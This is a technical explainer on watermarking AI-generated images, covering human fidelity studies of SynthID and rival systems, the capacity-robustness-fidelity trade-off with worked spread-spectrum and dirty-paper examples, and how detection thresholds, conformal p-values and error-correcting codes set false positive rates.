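PSNR is still useful for the narrower job of making detector comparisons fairer. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* scales every watermark to a PSNR of exactly 42 dB before comparing how well detectors find it, so no system can win simply by adding more signal. Two marks at 42 dB may still look very different, though.

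### What people noticed in Google's study

Gowal and colleagues call quality the hardest requirement to measure. They use PSNR and SSIM mostly to compare versions of SynthID during development, and rely on people to judge whether a mark is invisible. For the *SynthID-Image* paper of October 2025, they ran a large study of eight systems.

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures with Google's Imagen 2 model, at 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. The prompts covered 25 categories, including logos, pixel art, line drawings and historic photographs. For each watermarking system, they collected 10,000 ratings, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. Raters saw one picture at a time and looked for visible flaws, after training on examples of flaws caused by watermarks and by image generators. The study included ten dummy pictures with obvious flaws, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone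 who caught fewer than 70% of them.

The result for each system is an excess rate, which is the share of marked pictures in which raters reported flaws minus the share for unmarked pictures. Subtracting accounts for the flaws that generated pictures have without a watermark. If raters reported flaws in 20% of unmarked pictures and 25% of marked ones, the excess would be 5 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues would conclude that the watermark had created new visible flaws in at least 5% of pictures. They call this figure a lower bound, presumably because a mark that damages an already flawed picture doesn't add to the count.

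SynthID-O had the lowest excess rate, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp had the highest. The paper charts the rates without giving exact figures, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q did well on the automatic scores but badly with the raters. The overall agreement between scores and raters is less clear. According to the paper's main text, automatic scores "tend to correlate" with human judgement but miss obvious flaws, especially small ones. According to a caption, there was "little correlation". With only eight systems, one or two cases like Video Seal 0.0 could change which description fits.

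Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID, also ran this study. It chose the prompts, the image generator and the training examples, and it had spent years tuning SynthID on pictures its own staff found difficult. It also ran the competing systems at their default settings, which affects the ranking because any of them could have used a fainter mark. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, Pixel Seal's FLIP error was 0.024 at a strength of 0.15 and 0.051 at 0.4. The first is below TrustMark-Q's error at its default setting (0.040) and the second is above it.

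Meta's results partly agree with Google's. On pictures that Meta generated from Google's prompts, Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q also did much worse on Meta's visibility score than Video Seal 1.0 and InvisMark. This finding is fairly credible because the two companies are competitors. They disagree about TrustMark-P, which has the best visibility score in Meta's table but did not reach the top four in Google's study. Meta did not test SynthID-O, so the only evidence for SynthID-O's first place comes from Google.

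A study of this size can also miss a small loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues treat a watermark as invisible if the flaw rates for marked and unmarked pictures do not differ by a statistically significant amount. If raters flagged about 20% of pictures and all their ratings were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a mark that spoiled one picture in a hundred could easily pass. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames, so spoiling 1% of them would affect more than 100 million.

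### Side by side, or one at a time

Google's developers use a different test internally. They put the cover and the marked picture side by side, in random order, and try to pick out the marked one. They can zoom in, they know what earlier versions of the watermark looked like, and they chose many of the pictures for being hard to mark. They aim for a success rate close to chance, between 40% and 60%.

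This is a demanding test, but a score of 60% can still mean that the mark is sometimes visible. Someone who spots it in a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. Gowal and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that every system except SynthID did poorly when trained raters compared pictures side by side.

Which test to use depends on whether anyone will have the cover, the image before watermarking. The user of an image generator never sees it, so judging one picture at a time is the realistic test for generated pictures. Gowal and colleagues had outside raters judge pictures this way for that reason.

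A photographer has the original, so side-by-side comparison suits photographs, as does a score such as FLIP. Souček and colleagues suggest that a watermark should ideally change a photograph by no more than the camera's own noise. AI-edited pictures fall somewhere between photographs and wholly generated pictures. A person who has a model replace the background of a family portrait can still compare the faces with the original, so a mark that would be acceptable in a wholly generated picture might not be acceptable there.

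### Covers that are hard to mark

A watermark has to change the picture, and some pictures have very few places where a change will go unnoticed. Changes are easy to see in flat colour and in slow gradients, such as an evening sky, where a ripple interrupts the smooth progression viewers expect. In a black-and-white photograph, a mark that shifts red, green and blue by different amounts adds a tint where there should be no colour. Logos often combine several of these problems because they have a few uniform colours and sharp edges. Gowal and colleagues add pixel art, abstract paintings and sparse drawings to the list.

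Pixel Seal uses attenuation by just-noticeable differences, which makes the watermark fainter in flat areas. A nearly uniform picture therefore carries little signal anywhere, and the watermark may become both invisible and unreadable.

Standard test sets contain few pictures such as logos and line drawings. Kazempourradi and colleagues used 85 images from collections of photographs and panoramas, so good scores on them are weak evidence of fidelity on logos. Learned scores mostly come from networks trained on ordinary photographs and may be inaccurate for line drawings. Google handles so many images that even rare types turn up constantly, so its developers keep a collection of them for testing.

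One solution is to leave the worst cases unmarked. Gowal and colleagues say that this can significantly improve the trade-off between robustness and fidelity for everything else. Suppose an encoder has a single strength setting, and its mark stays invisible up to a strength of 0.2 in ordinary photographs but only up to 0.05 in nearly blank pictures. If the designer insists on invisibility everywhere, every photograph has to be marked at 0.05, and more marks will be lost to compression and cropping. Exempting the blank pictures lets the designer use the full 0.2 for photographs. Real encoders adapt to each picture, so the conflict is less severe. But the same network still marks every picture, and if training penalises every visible trace on a blank background, the network will tend to produce fainter marks in general.

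Nearly uniform pictures are easy to filter out using basic statistics of their pixel values. Leaving them unmarked may also help security, because an attacker who can guess what the unmarked picture looked like can more easily isolate the watermark.

The filter leaves some AI-made pictures without a watermark. If a company exempts 2% of its output, its detector can find at most 98% of the company's pictures, even before anyone edits them. A developer who reports fidelity and detection only for watermarked pictures will leave this loss out of both figures. The loss matters little for a plain blue rectangle, but it would matter more if the filter also exempted simple graphics that someone might later need to trace, such as a fake company logo or a forged official notice.

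## Why do fidelity, robustness and message length conflict?

People will tolerate only so much change in a picture, and all the bits of the message have to share it. In a longer message each bit gets a smaller share, so less damage is needed to make the decoder misread it. Cao and colleagues say more generally that raising capacity can lower quality, increase bit errors or make the mark less robust to edits. We can see where the conflict comes from by working through a simple mark by hand, but it is harder to tell how close today's systems are to the limit.

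### A mark made by hand

Additive spread-spectrum watermarking can hide a payload of 100 bits in a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all. Each bit has its own pattern, a fixed list of 65,536 values that are all +1 or −1, and any two patterns agree on exactly half the pixels. To write a 1, the encoder multiplies that bit's pattern by a small amplitude *a* and adds the result to the picture. To write a 0, it subtracts the result instead.

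At a PSNR of 42 dB, the typical change to a pixel is 2.03 brightness levels out of 255. The squared changes from the 100 patterns add up, so 100 · *a*² = 2.03². Each pattern therefore changes a pixel by *a* ≈ 0.2 levels, which is too small for a bit to be read from any single pixel.

To read a bit, the decoder multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value there and averages the results. The other 99 patterns cancel out because each matches this one on half the pixels and differs on the other half. That leaves +0.2 for a 1 or −0.2 for a 0, plus any disturbance. Suppose for now that the decoder has the cover and subtracts it, and that an edit has added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to every pixel. Averaging over 65,536 pixels divides that standard deviation by 256, the square root of the number of pixels, which leaves 0.039. The average then lies about 5.2 standard deviations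 from zero, so noise pushes it past zero and causes a misread only about once in ten million bits.

In general, the distance from zero in standard deviations is

(*A* / *σ*) · √(*K* / *n*)

Here *A* is the typical change to a pixel, *σ* is the noise, *K* is the number of pixels that survive and *n* is the number of payload bits. A better picture means a smaller *A*, a harsher edit means a larger *σ* or a smaller *K*, and a longer message means a larger *n*. All of them reduce the distance:

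| Version | PSNR (dB) | Standard deviations from zero | Bits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mark | 42 | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Half the amplitude | 48 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| Only a quarter of the pixels left | 42 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 400 bits instead of 100 | 42 | 2.6 | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the decoder has only about a 62% chance of reading all 100 bits correctly, and about a 15% chance for the 400-bit payload. The third version also assumes that the decoder is given the position of its quarter within the picture.

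Learned marks behave in much the same way. In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) measured this signal-to-noise ratio in the outputs of trained decoders for 10,000 pictures. For Pixel Seal, the ratio was 3.07 in unedited pictures, 2.21 after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 1.73 after a crop.

### Writing on dirty paper

A blind decoder doesn't have the original picture, so it can't subtract it. If the picture's brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the total disturbance rises from 10 to about 51. The average now lies only one standard deviation from zero, so the decoder misreads about 15% of the bits. Removing the added noise would hardly help, because nearly all of the disturbance comes from the picture. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, point out that additive marks can therefore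 carry little information even when nobody edits the picture.

The encoder, however, knows the cover. In 1983 the information theorist Max Costa studied a sender who knows about some interference in advance and a receiver who does not. He compared this to writing on dirty paper, where the writer can see the dirt but the reader cannot tell dirt from ink. The obvious guess is that the dirt acts as extra noise. Costa proved that, when both the dirt and the noise are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), the dirt costs nothing. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)*, a teaching text, calls this the most surprising theorem in its field. The capacity is

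*C* = ½ · log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits per pixel

where *P* is the mean squared change that the encoder may make and *N* is the variance of the noise. The cover does not appear in the formula at all. In the example *P* is 4.1 and *N* is 100, so each pixel can carry 0.029 bits and the whole picture about 1,900. If the decoder treats the cover as noise, *N* becomes 2,600 and the limit falls to about 75 bits. The hand-made mark tries to send 100, so no error-correcting code could make it reliable.

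Fidelity, robustness and message length still conflict, but the starting capacity is much higher. Halving the watermark's amplitude cuts capacity from 1,900 bits to about 480, and so does losing three-quarters of the pixels.

To achieve this, Costa's encoder has many ways to write each message and picks one that the cover already nearly matches. Costa's proof shows that good codes of this kind exist, but it relies on random codes that nobody could use in practice. The encoder cannot instead subtract the cover and then write the message, because, as TU Berlin's *Dirty-Paper Coding and Lattice Precoding* explains, the subtraction would use up far more than the permitted change. In a photograph, it would erase the picture.

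Real pictures are not Gaussian, but according to *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (2025), later work extended the result to interference of any distribution, as long as the noise is Gaussian. That condition is harder to meet because cropping and rotation are very different from random noise.

### Rounding to a grid

Chen and Wornell proposed a practical way to use the encoder's knowledge of the cover, called *quantization index modulation*. For example, the encoder can hide one bit in a brightness value using a grid with a spacing of 8. It rounds the value to the nearest multiple of 8 (such as 96 or 104) to write a 0, or to the nearest midpoint between multiples (such as 100 or 108) to write a 1. A value of 101 becomes 104 for a 0 and 100 for a 1. The decoder reads the bit from the closest point of either kind, so it doesn't need the original value. It reads the bit correctly as long as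 editing has moved the marked value by less than 2.

For a grid spacing of Δ, the mean squared change is Δ²/12 and the largest safe disturbance is Δ/4. Wider spacing therefore makes the mark more robust but also more visible. Writing two bits per value instead of one would require four interleaved grids instead of two, so their points would be closer together.

At 42 dB the spacing for single pixels is about 7, so noise of 10 levels would ruin the message. But the encoder can round the 100 averages from the hand-made mark instead of individual pixels. At the same 42 dB, each average gets a grid with a spacing of 0.70, which tolerates a disturbance of 0.175. The noise in each average is 0.039, so the margin is about 4.5 standard deviations, and the decoder misreads roughly 7 bits in a million without ever seeing the cover. The additive mark misread 15% under the same conditions. (The calculation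 assumes that the encoder and decoder share a random shift of each grid, which keeps the average change the same for every cover.)

Chen and Wornell proved that a refined version of their method reaches Costa's limit when the noise is Gaussian, and that the basic version comes close.

The method depends on the decoder's grid lining up with the encoder's. If someone brightens a picture by 2%, a value of 200 becomes 204, which turns a 0 into a 1 when the grid spacing is 8. Scagliola's *Digital watermarking methods applied to non additive channels* devotes a chapter to this vulnerability and to countermeasures. Cropping is worse for the version that rounds averages, because the encoder adjusted the average over the full picture, and the average over a quarter of it can land anywhere on the grid.

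Costa's own method has a similar weakness. *On Compound Channels With Side Information at the Transmitter* (Mitran, Devroye and Tarokh, 2006) notes that it does not apply when the channel strengthens or weakens the signal by a fixed but unpredictable factor, as can happen in radio. Changing a picture's contrast has much the same effect. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on capacity for channels with this kind of uncertainty.

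A learned encoder also receives the cover, so it could in principle learn tricks like these, as well as ways to survive crops, but it is unclear how much of the available capacity it learns to use in practice.

### Counting the pictures near a cover

By 2025 the best robust systems carried roughly 100 to 200 bits at more than 40 dB, and many researchers suspected these systems were near the limit. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate that limit. Several of these Oxford and Meta researchers also worked on Pixel Seal.

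A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 whole numbers from 0 to 255, or a point in a space with 196,608 dimensions. All possible pictures form a grid of points inside a cube. Each message needs its own marked picture, so the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of pictures the encoder may use. If it may use all of them, the capacity is the size of the uncompressed picture, 1.57 million bits.

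A minimum PSNR restricts the encoder to a ball around the cover. At 42 dB, the ball's radius is 2.03 · √196,608, or about 900 levels. Counting the grid points inside it gives a capacity of about 600,000 bits for a mid-grey cover, or 3.06 bits per colour value. (The paper calls these "bits per pixel" but counts red, green and blue separately.) Mid-grey is the best case because it lies at the centre of the cube of possible images. If every value is 0 or 255, the cover is at a corner and most of the ball lies outside the cube. This reduces the capacity by at most one bit per colour value, so about 400,000 bits remain.

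Edits reduce the number of messages a watermark can carry by making different pictures identical. Petrov and colleagues model each edit as a matrix applied to the picture's pixel values, followed by rounding to whole levels. Where the matrix squeezes the space of pictures, neighbouring pictures merge and can no longer carry different messages. Where it stretches the space, no new pictures are created. By this reasoning, a mark that must survive a crop to a quarter of the picture could still carry about 98,000 bits at 40 dB.

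This estimate can err in either direction because of the rounding, so the paper also gives a much more cautious lower bound for a grey cover at 42 dB:

| Edit that the mark must survive | Cautious lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 602,353 |
| Mildest of three crops | 20,958 |
| Middle crop | 3,013 |
| Most severe crop | 904 |
| Rotation by 15° | 16,502 |
| Rotation by 30° | 14,676 |
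| Simplified JPEG, strongest setting tested | 26,273 |

A flip does not reduce how much data the image can carry because it only rearranges the pixels. The other figures are far below 600,000, but even the lowest is several times what most current systems carry.

The lowest figures are also the least certain. The exact calculation is only feasible for tiny pictures, so Petrov and colleagues did it at 16 by 16 pixels, then scaled the result of between three and four bits up to 904. The table also assumes that the decoder knows the cover image. For blind decoding, they subtract up to 10,240 bits, an estimate based on how compactly neural networks can compress a picture. That leaves most of the 98,000 bits, but it is more than the cautious bounds for the two harsher crops, so those bounds don't guarantee any capacity for a blind decoder.

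Subtracting 10,240 bits may also be too little, because this count treats two photographs that differ only in camera noise as the same cover. However, Costa's theorem suggests that it shouldn't matter much whether the decoder has access to the cover, but only under his assumptions about noise.

### One grey picture

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty of real conditions explains the gap. They retrained Video Seal on the easiest task they could devise. The cover was always the same plain grey picture, nobody edited it, and the training penalised only the message errors and the mean squared change. They then compared it with some much simpler methods:

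| Method | Bits | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 | 51.5 | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 | 40.1 | 89.6% |
| One linear layer each for encoder and decoder | 2,048 | 40.4 | 100% |
| Video Seal on 64 small tiles | 32,768 | 41.7 | 100% |
| Handcrafted rule | 456,509 | 42.0 | 100% |

Video Seal could not learn to write 1,024 bits reliably, although the theory allows about 600,000. The linear encoder learned to do so using essentially the same method as the hand-made mark, which adds or subtracts one pattern per bit, except that training chooses the patterns.

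Video Seal could hide 512 bits in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, but it did little better with 64 times as many pixels. Cutting the larger picture into 64 tiles and marking each one separately gave 64 times the capacity of the small picture, so Video Seal leaves most of the larger picture's capacity unused when it marks the whole picture at once.

The handcrafted rule needs no training. At 42 dB, the encoder can change every colour value by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 levels without leaving the ball. Each value therefore carries log₂5, or 2.32 bits, and all 196,608 values together carry 456,509 bits. The cover is known to be plain grey, so the decoder can read each digit directly from the pixel. The 42 dB figure is for the worst case, in which every value moves by 2, and a typical message would score about 45 dB.

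Petrov and colleagues conclude that Video Seal is limited by its architecture or training, which seems right for this task. Their result is weaker evidence about robust watermarks, because the winning methods did not have to survive any distortion, and the handcrafted message would not withstand even light JPEG compression. Video Seal was designed to spread its message redundantly so that it survives damage. A network built that way might do badly on a task that doesn't require robustness and still be fairly close to the limit on one that does.

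### What the bounds assume

The hand-made example allowed 1,900 bits in a greyscale picture, while Petrov and colleagues allow 600,000 in a colour one. Colour accounts for a factor of three, and noise for almost all of the rest. In their calculation, the only disturbance besides the edit itself is rounding to whole levels, which has a variance of about 1/12. Using that variance in Costa's formula, instead of the example's 100, gives 2.8 bits per colour value, close to their 3.06. With noise of 10 levels, the formula gives only about 5,700 bits for the colour picture. If a crop also removes three-quarters of the pixels and the designer wants 48 dB, the limit falls to about 360 bits, compared with the 256 that Pixel Seal carries. Designers do not generally require a mark to survive exactly this combination, but the gap between the theoretical limit and what a real mark carries depends heavily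 on the damage assumed.

JPEG matters here because its rounding step adds something like noise. Petrov and colleagues replace that nonlinear step with one much like HiDDeN's JPEG-Mask, which drops the finest patterns and leaves the rest unchanged. Real JPEG also rounds the strengths of the remaining patterns. At quality 50, the standard table for brightness rounds each strength to a multiple of a number between 10 and 121, depending on the pattern. A 42 dB mark spread evenly over the patterns changes each strength by only about 2, so rounding would remove most of it. The encoder can make larger changes to fewer patterns, but then it has far fewer places to store the message. The bound of 26,273 bits for simplified JPEG is therefore probably much too high for real JPEG.

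The calculations also treat one edit at a time and assume its details are fixed. A real decoder has no record of whether someone has cropped, rotated or compressed a picture, and often they have done all three. Finding the right alignment may take few bits, since 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million possible positions. It is harder to make one marked picture work for every edit on the list. With the grid methods, for example, a mark that is excellent against noise can fail against a crop. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds leave out combinations of edits.

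PSNR is a poor measure of visibility, as Meta's own results with Video Seal and Souček and colleagues' argument against pixel losses suggest. This probably matters little for the bound without edits, because nearly all the pictures in the ball look like the cover with fine, even noise of about two levels. Even if the encoder could change only a tenth of the picture, about 60,000 bits would be left. PSNR's weakness matters more once the mark has to survive compression or blurring, because the patterns that survive are the coarse ones, and people notice coarse patterns more easily in skies and walls.

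Finally, the bounds assume that nobody is trying to erase the mark. Random noise mostly misses the payload, but an attacker can aim the same amount of change at it. Earlier theorists, including Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan in 2003, treated watermarking as a game in which the hider and the attacker can each change the picture only by a limited amount. Petrov and colleagues set that approach aside because it models attacks as changes to pixel values, whereas crops and rotations move pixels around. Their criticism is fair, but their own bounds don't account for a determined attacker, who may leave no usable capacity.

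### Larger networks, or better use of small ones

The best evidence that robust systems have room to improve is a robust system that carries more. Petrov and colleagues enlarged Video Seal, let it change all three colour channels instead of brightness alone, and trained it on real pictures with the usual edits. They called the result Chunky Seal. The table compares the two on large photographs:

| | Chunky Seal | Video Seal |
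|---|---|---|
| Payload (bits) | 1,024 | 256 |
| Adjustable numbers in the encoder | 1,023 million | 11 million |
| Adjustable numbers in the decoder | 774 million | 33 million |
| PSNR (dB), higher is better | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| LPIPS, lower is better | 0.0085 | 0.0019 |
| Bit accuracy after JPEG, quality 50–80 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Bit accuracy after a crop that keeps 55% | 86.9% | 52.7% |
| Time to mark a picture (seconds) | 0.27 | 0.06 |

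The paper describes Chunky Seal's quality and robustness as comparable, which is true of quality measured by PSNR and of robustness to most edits. But its LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, is more than four times worse. Chunky Seal is more robust to severe crops and slightly less robust to JPEG compression.

Bit accuracies for payloads of different lengths are hard to compare directly. A fairer measure is the number of message bits that an ideal error-correcting code could deliver. If a share *p* of the *n* bits is wrong and the errors are independent, that number is

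*n* · [1 + *p* · log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)]

After JPEG compression, this gives about 930 bits for Chunky Seal and 250 for Video Seal, so Chunky Seal keeps most of its fourfold advantage on these pictures.

The advantage is somewhat smaller in other tests. When Petrov and colleagues shrank marked photographs from COCO, another standard collection, to 32% of their size, Chunky Seal read 94.7% of the bits correctly and Video Seal read 97.7%. By the same formula, those rates correspond to about 720 bits for Chunky Seal and 215 for Video Seal. Petrov and colleagues concede that Chunky Seal's size and delays make it difficult to use at scale or on a user's own device.

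Gesny and Giboulot argue that a larger network is the wrong solution. Current decoders reduce a picture to a list of numbers, then read each payload bit as a plus or a minus. Each sign can carry only one bit, however clear the signal is. They also found that much of the list goes unused because its entries largely repeat one another. They kept Pixel Seal's architecture except for the decoder's last layer, and trained the model to use every direction in the list evenly. In their tests, it carried up to 656 bits at 48 dB, about two and a half times as many as Pixel Seal.

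That figure also assumes ideal error correction, and the comparison somewhat favors the new system because Pixel Seal was built for 256 bits and could not have scored higher. Still, the result suggests that training can recover some of the missing capacity without a network as large as Chunky Seal. Image quality was slightly worse at the same 48 dB, with an LPIPS (lower is better) of 0.0047 for the new system and 0.0034 for Pixel Seal.

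## When do recovered bits count as a match?

A decoder returns a full string of bits for any picture, even an unmarked one. About half the bits from an unmarked picture will agree with any given payload by chance. After cropping and compression, perhaps 80% of the bits from a marked picture will agree with its payload. Whoever runs the detector needs a rule for how many bits must agree to count as a match.

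### Counting matching bits

Take a company that puts the same 100-bit payload in every picture it generates and only wants to know whether a picture is one of its own. The usual rule is to count the decoded bits that agree with the payload and flag the picture if the count reaches a threshold *k*. If each bit of an unmarked picture matches with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a false positive is as likely as getting at least *k* heads in *n* coin flips:

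FPR(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2^*n*, summed over *i* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* bits match. For 100 bits, the sum is 0.18% at a threshold of 65 and 0.09% at 66, so a company that accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 66 matching bits.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* points out that that rate is too high for a platform such as Facebook, which receives billions of images a day. A rate of one in a million raises the threshold to 74 matching bits out of 100, so the detector can still recognise a marked picture after misreading up to 26 bits.

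Longer payloads need a smaller share of matching bits to keep false matches equally rare. To limit the chance of a false match to one in a million, Kazempourradi and colleagues required 30 of 32 bits (94%) for the shortest image payloads they tested, but only 167 of 256 (65%) for Pixel Seal. A 16-bit payload cannot reach that rate, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

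### Searching a million users

Now suppose the company gives each of a million users a different random payload and wants to know who made a picture. It has to compare the decoded string with all million payloads, and each comparison is another chance for a coincidence. With *N* users the false positive rate becomes

FPR(*k*, *N*) = 1 − (1 − FPR(*k*))^*N* ≈ *N* · FPR(*k*)

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. If the company kept its threshold of 74, about 57% of unmarked pictures would match at least one user. It needs a much stricter threshold:

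| False positive rate for the whole search | Bits needed, one known payload | Bits needed, a million payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 66 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| 1 in a million | 74 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

With the stricter threshold, the company misses many real matches. If an edit leaves each bit with an 80% chance of being right, a marked picture has at least 74 matching bits about 94% of the time, but at least 85 only 13% of the time. The company could usually identify such a picture as its own but seldom trace it to the user who made it.

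Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, used this test on an image generator they had altered to put a 48-bit payload in every picture. To keep the false positive rate at one in a million, they raised the threshold from 41 bits for a single payload to 44 bits for 1,000 users. To test 100,000 users, they trained 1,000 versions of the generator and simulated the remaining users with random payloads. They found the right user for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression. They never named the wrong user. The test usually fails by naming nobody, because a picture damaged enough to resemble someone else's payload would almost always fall below the threshold.

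### When the coin flips are not fair

The formula assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are unrelated to the payload. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) justifies this by having the provider choose the payload at random. Each bit then has an even chance of matching, whatever biases the decoder has.

But the provider chooses a payload once and may keep it for years. The formula gives the average false positive rate over all possible payloads, and the rate for the chosen one can be very different. In an extreme case, a decoder might return the same string for every unmarked picture. With a threshold of 74, nearly every payload would then produce no false positives, and about one in a million would match every unmarked picture.

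Real decoders can be biased. In an early version of the Stable Signature decoder, Fernandez and colleagues found one bit that came out as 1 for 95% of unmarked pictures, and other bits that tended to rise and fall together. If such biases lined up with the payload, so that each bit matched 60% of the time instead of 50%, a threshold of 74 would give a false positive rate of 0.24%, about 2,400 times the intended rate of one in a million. For this reason, *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) leaves the matching probability in the formula as a variable and says that it should ideally be close to 0.5. Numbering users 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary would be especially risky, because their payloads would all begin with a long run of zeros and a decoder biased towards 0 could match them all at once.

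Fernandez and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a last step to the decoder, called *whitening*, which shifts and mixes the output values so that they average zero and are uncorrelated on a sample of unmarked pictures. For 68% of pictures, the most biased bit then came out as 1, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coins. They also checked 1.4 million unmarked photographs against ten random payloads. The false positive rate followed the formula closely, though at rates below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted.

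This is good evidence for the formula down to about that rate. It provides little evidence about lower rates, because 14 million comparisons should produce only about 14 chance matches at a rate of one in a million. A search over a million users relies on a rate of one in a trillion for each user, which nobody has checked directly.

Developers disagree about how far to trust the formula. Souček and colleagues say a key advantage of counting bits is that it gives a reliable false positive rate without rigorous calibration on unmarked pictures, though they state their assumption that an unmarked picture is equally likely to produce any message. Gowal and colleagues reject that assumption, citing the biased bits in *The Stable Signature*, which shares a lead author, Pierre Fernandez, with *Pixel Seal*.

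For Pixel Seal, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the number of matching bits in unmarked pictures closely followed the coin-flip distribution. The highest count in any comparison was 158, below the threshold of 167. But they had only 85 images, and finding no false matches in so few is consistent with a false-match rate as high as 4.2%. The formula seems a reasonable guide only for a decoder that someone has checked on a large and varied set of pictures.

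### Calibrating on real pictures

Google DeepMind's developers set SynthID's threshold using real pictures instead. The decoder gives every picture a detection score, *s*, which is separate from the payload bits. The developers collect *n* unmarked pictures that they did not use in training and record the score of each. For a new picture *x* they then compute a *conformal p-value*:

*p*₀(*x*) = (1 + number of unmarked examples that score at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

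If four of 9,999 unmarked examples score at least as high as the new picture, *p*₀ is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. The detector flags the picture if *p*₀ is at most a chosen limit *α*, such as 0.001.

This keeps the false positive rate at or below *α*, whatever the distribution of the scores. If the new picture is unmarked and comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to hold any of the 10,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 10,000 chance of being among the top ten.

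The guarantee depends on the new picture resembling the examples, so a detector calibrated on photographs could have a higher false positive rate on logos. The developers can change the examples, which is much easier than retraining the decoder. They can also include several edited copies of each example, but this raises the guaranteed limit to 2*α*. Gowal and colleagues say they have never seen the method lose accuracy in this way. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of examples the developers might have collected, so one unlucky set can give a somewhat higher false positive rate.

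Conformal p-values avoid assumptions but need a lot of data. With *n* unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false positive rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 pictures, and a rate of one in a trillion requires about a trillion. Conformal p-values therefore work well for detection but cannot replace the formula in a search over a million users.

A second p-value compares the new picture with *n* marked examples:

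*p*₁(*x*) = (1 + number of marked examples that score at most *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p*₀ means the score is surprisingly high for an unmarked picture, and a small *p*₁ means it is surprisingly low for a marked one. Gowal and colleagues use the pair to control both kinds of error by letting the detector abstain. One simple rule is to answer "marked" if only *p*₀ is below *α*, answer "unmarked" if only *p*₁ is, and abstain otherwise. The detector then mislabels at most a share *α* of unmarked pictures and at most the same share of marked ones. If heavy editing makes the two groups' scores overlap, the detector abstains more often instead of making more mistakes, provided the marked examples include pictures with similar edits.

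### From bits to whole payloads

A detector can tolerate 26 wrong bits out of 100 because it compares them with a known payload, but reading an unknown customer number requires every bit to be correct. If errors were independent, a decoder with 99% bit accuracy would recover a full 100-bit payload only 37% of the time. SynthID-O read 98.07% of its bits correctly when Gowal and colleagues applied each of their edits at its harshest setting. By the same arithmetic, it would recover all 136 bits only about 7% of the time.

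Payload accuracy is probably higher than 37% in practice, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures. Suppose that, of 100 marked pictures, 98 are nearly untouched and two are so damaged that the decoder can only guess. It reads every bit of the 98 correctly and half the bits of the other two, so bit accuracy is 99% and payload accuracy is 98%. At the other extreme, if every picture had one wrong bit out of 100, bit accuracy would still be 99% but payload accuracy would be zero.

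Errors also cluster in pictures that are hard to mark, even when the edit is the same. Fernandez and colleagues could not read the payload at all from a crop of blue sky. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that most learned marks did worst on their smallest photographs, which have fewer pixels per bit.

Their measurements show how much this clustering matters. With Pixel Seal set slightly fainter than its default, they read 98.8% of bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 75. If errors were independent, they would have recovered all 256 bits in about 4.5% of images, but they did so in 31.8%. Chunky Seal's bit accuracy was 93.4%. At that rate, independent errors would make it practically impossible to recover all 1,024 bits, but they recovered them in three of the 85 images.

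### Spending bits on error correction

A designer can improve payload accuracy by using some of the bits to correct errors in the others. TrustMark's encoder writes 100 bits into a picture. Under one of its settings, 61 are data, 35 are parity bits computed from the data, and four record which setting the encoder used. The parity bits come from a BCH code, a standard kind of error-correcting code, which ensures that any two valid 96-bit strings differ in at least 11 places. If the decoder misreads five of those 96 bits, the result differs from the correct string in five places and from every other valid string in at least six, so the software can restore the correct one. If the decoder misreads six or more, the software usually reports failure but occasionally returns the wrong string.

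The source code in Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2* offers four such settings, each of which spends seven parity bits for every error it can repair. The last two columns below are calculations that assume independent errors in marked pictures and fair coin flips in unmarked ones:

| Data bits | Parity bits | Errors it can repair | Payload accuracy at 95% bit accuracy | Random strings that pass as valid |
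|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 8 | 95% | 0.0002% |
| 61 | 35 | 5 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 68 | 28 | 4 | 47% | 1.3% |
| 75 | 21 | 3 | 29% | 7% |

Without any parity bits, a 61-bit payload would come back whole only 4% of the time at 95% bit accuracy.

The average number of errors is a poor guide to how many a code must repair. Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* says that 96% bit accuracy means allowing for four errors in 100 bits, which a code can correct using about 30 bits. But if four errors is the average, about a third of pictures would have more than four, even if the errors were independent.

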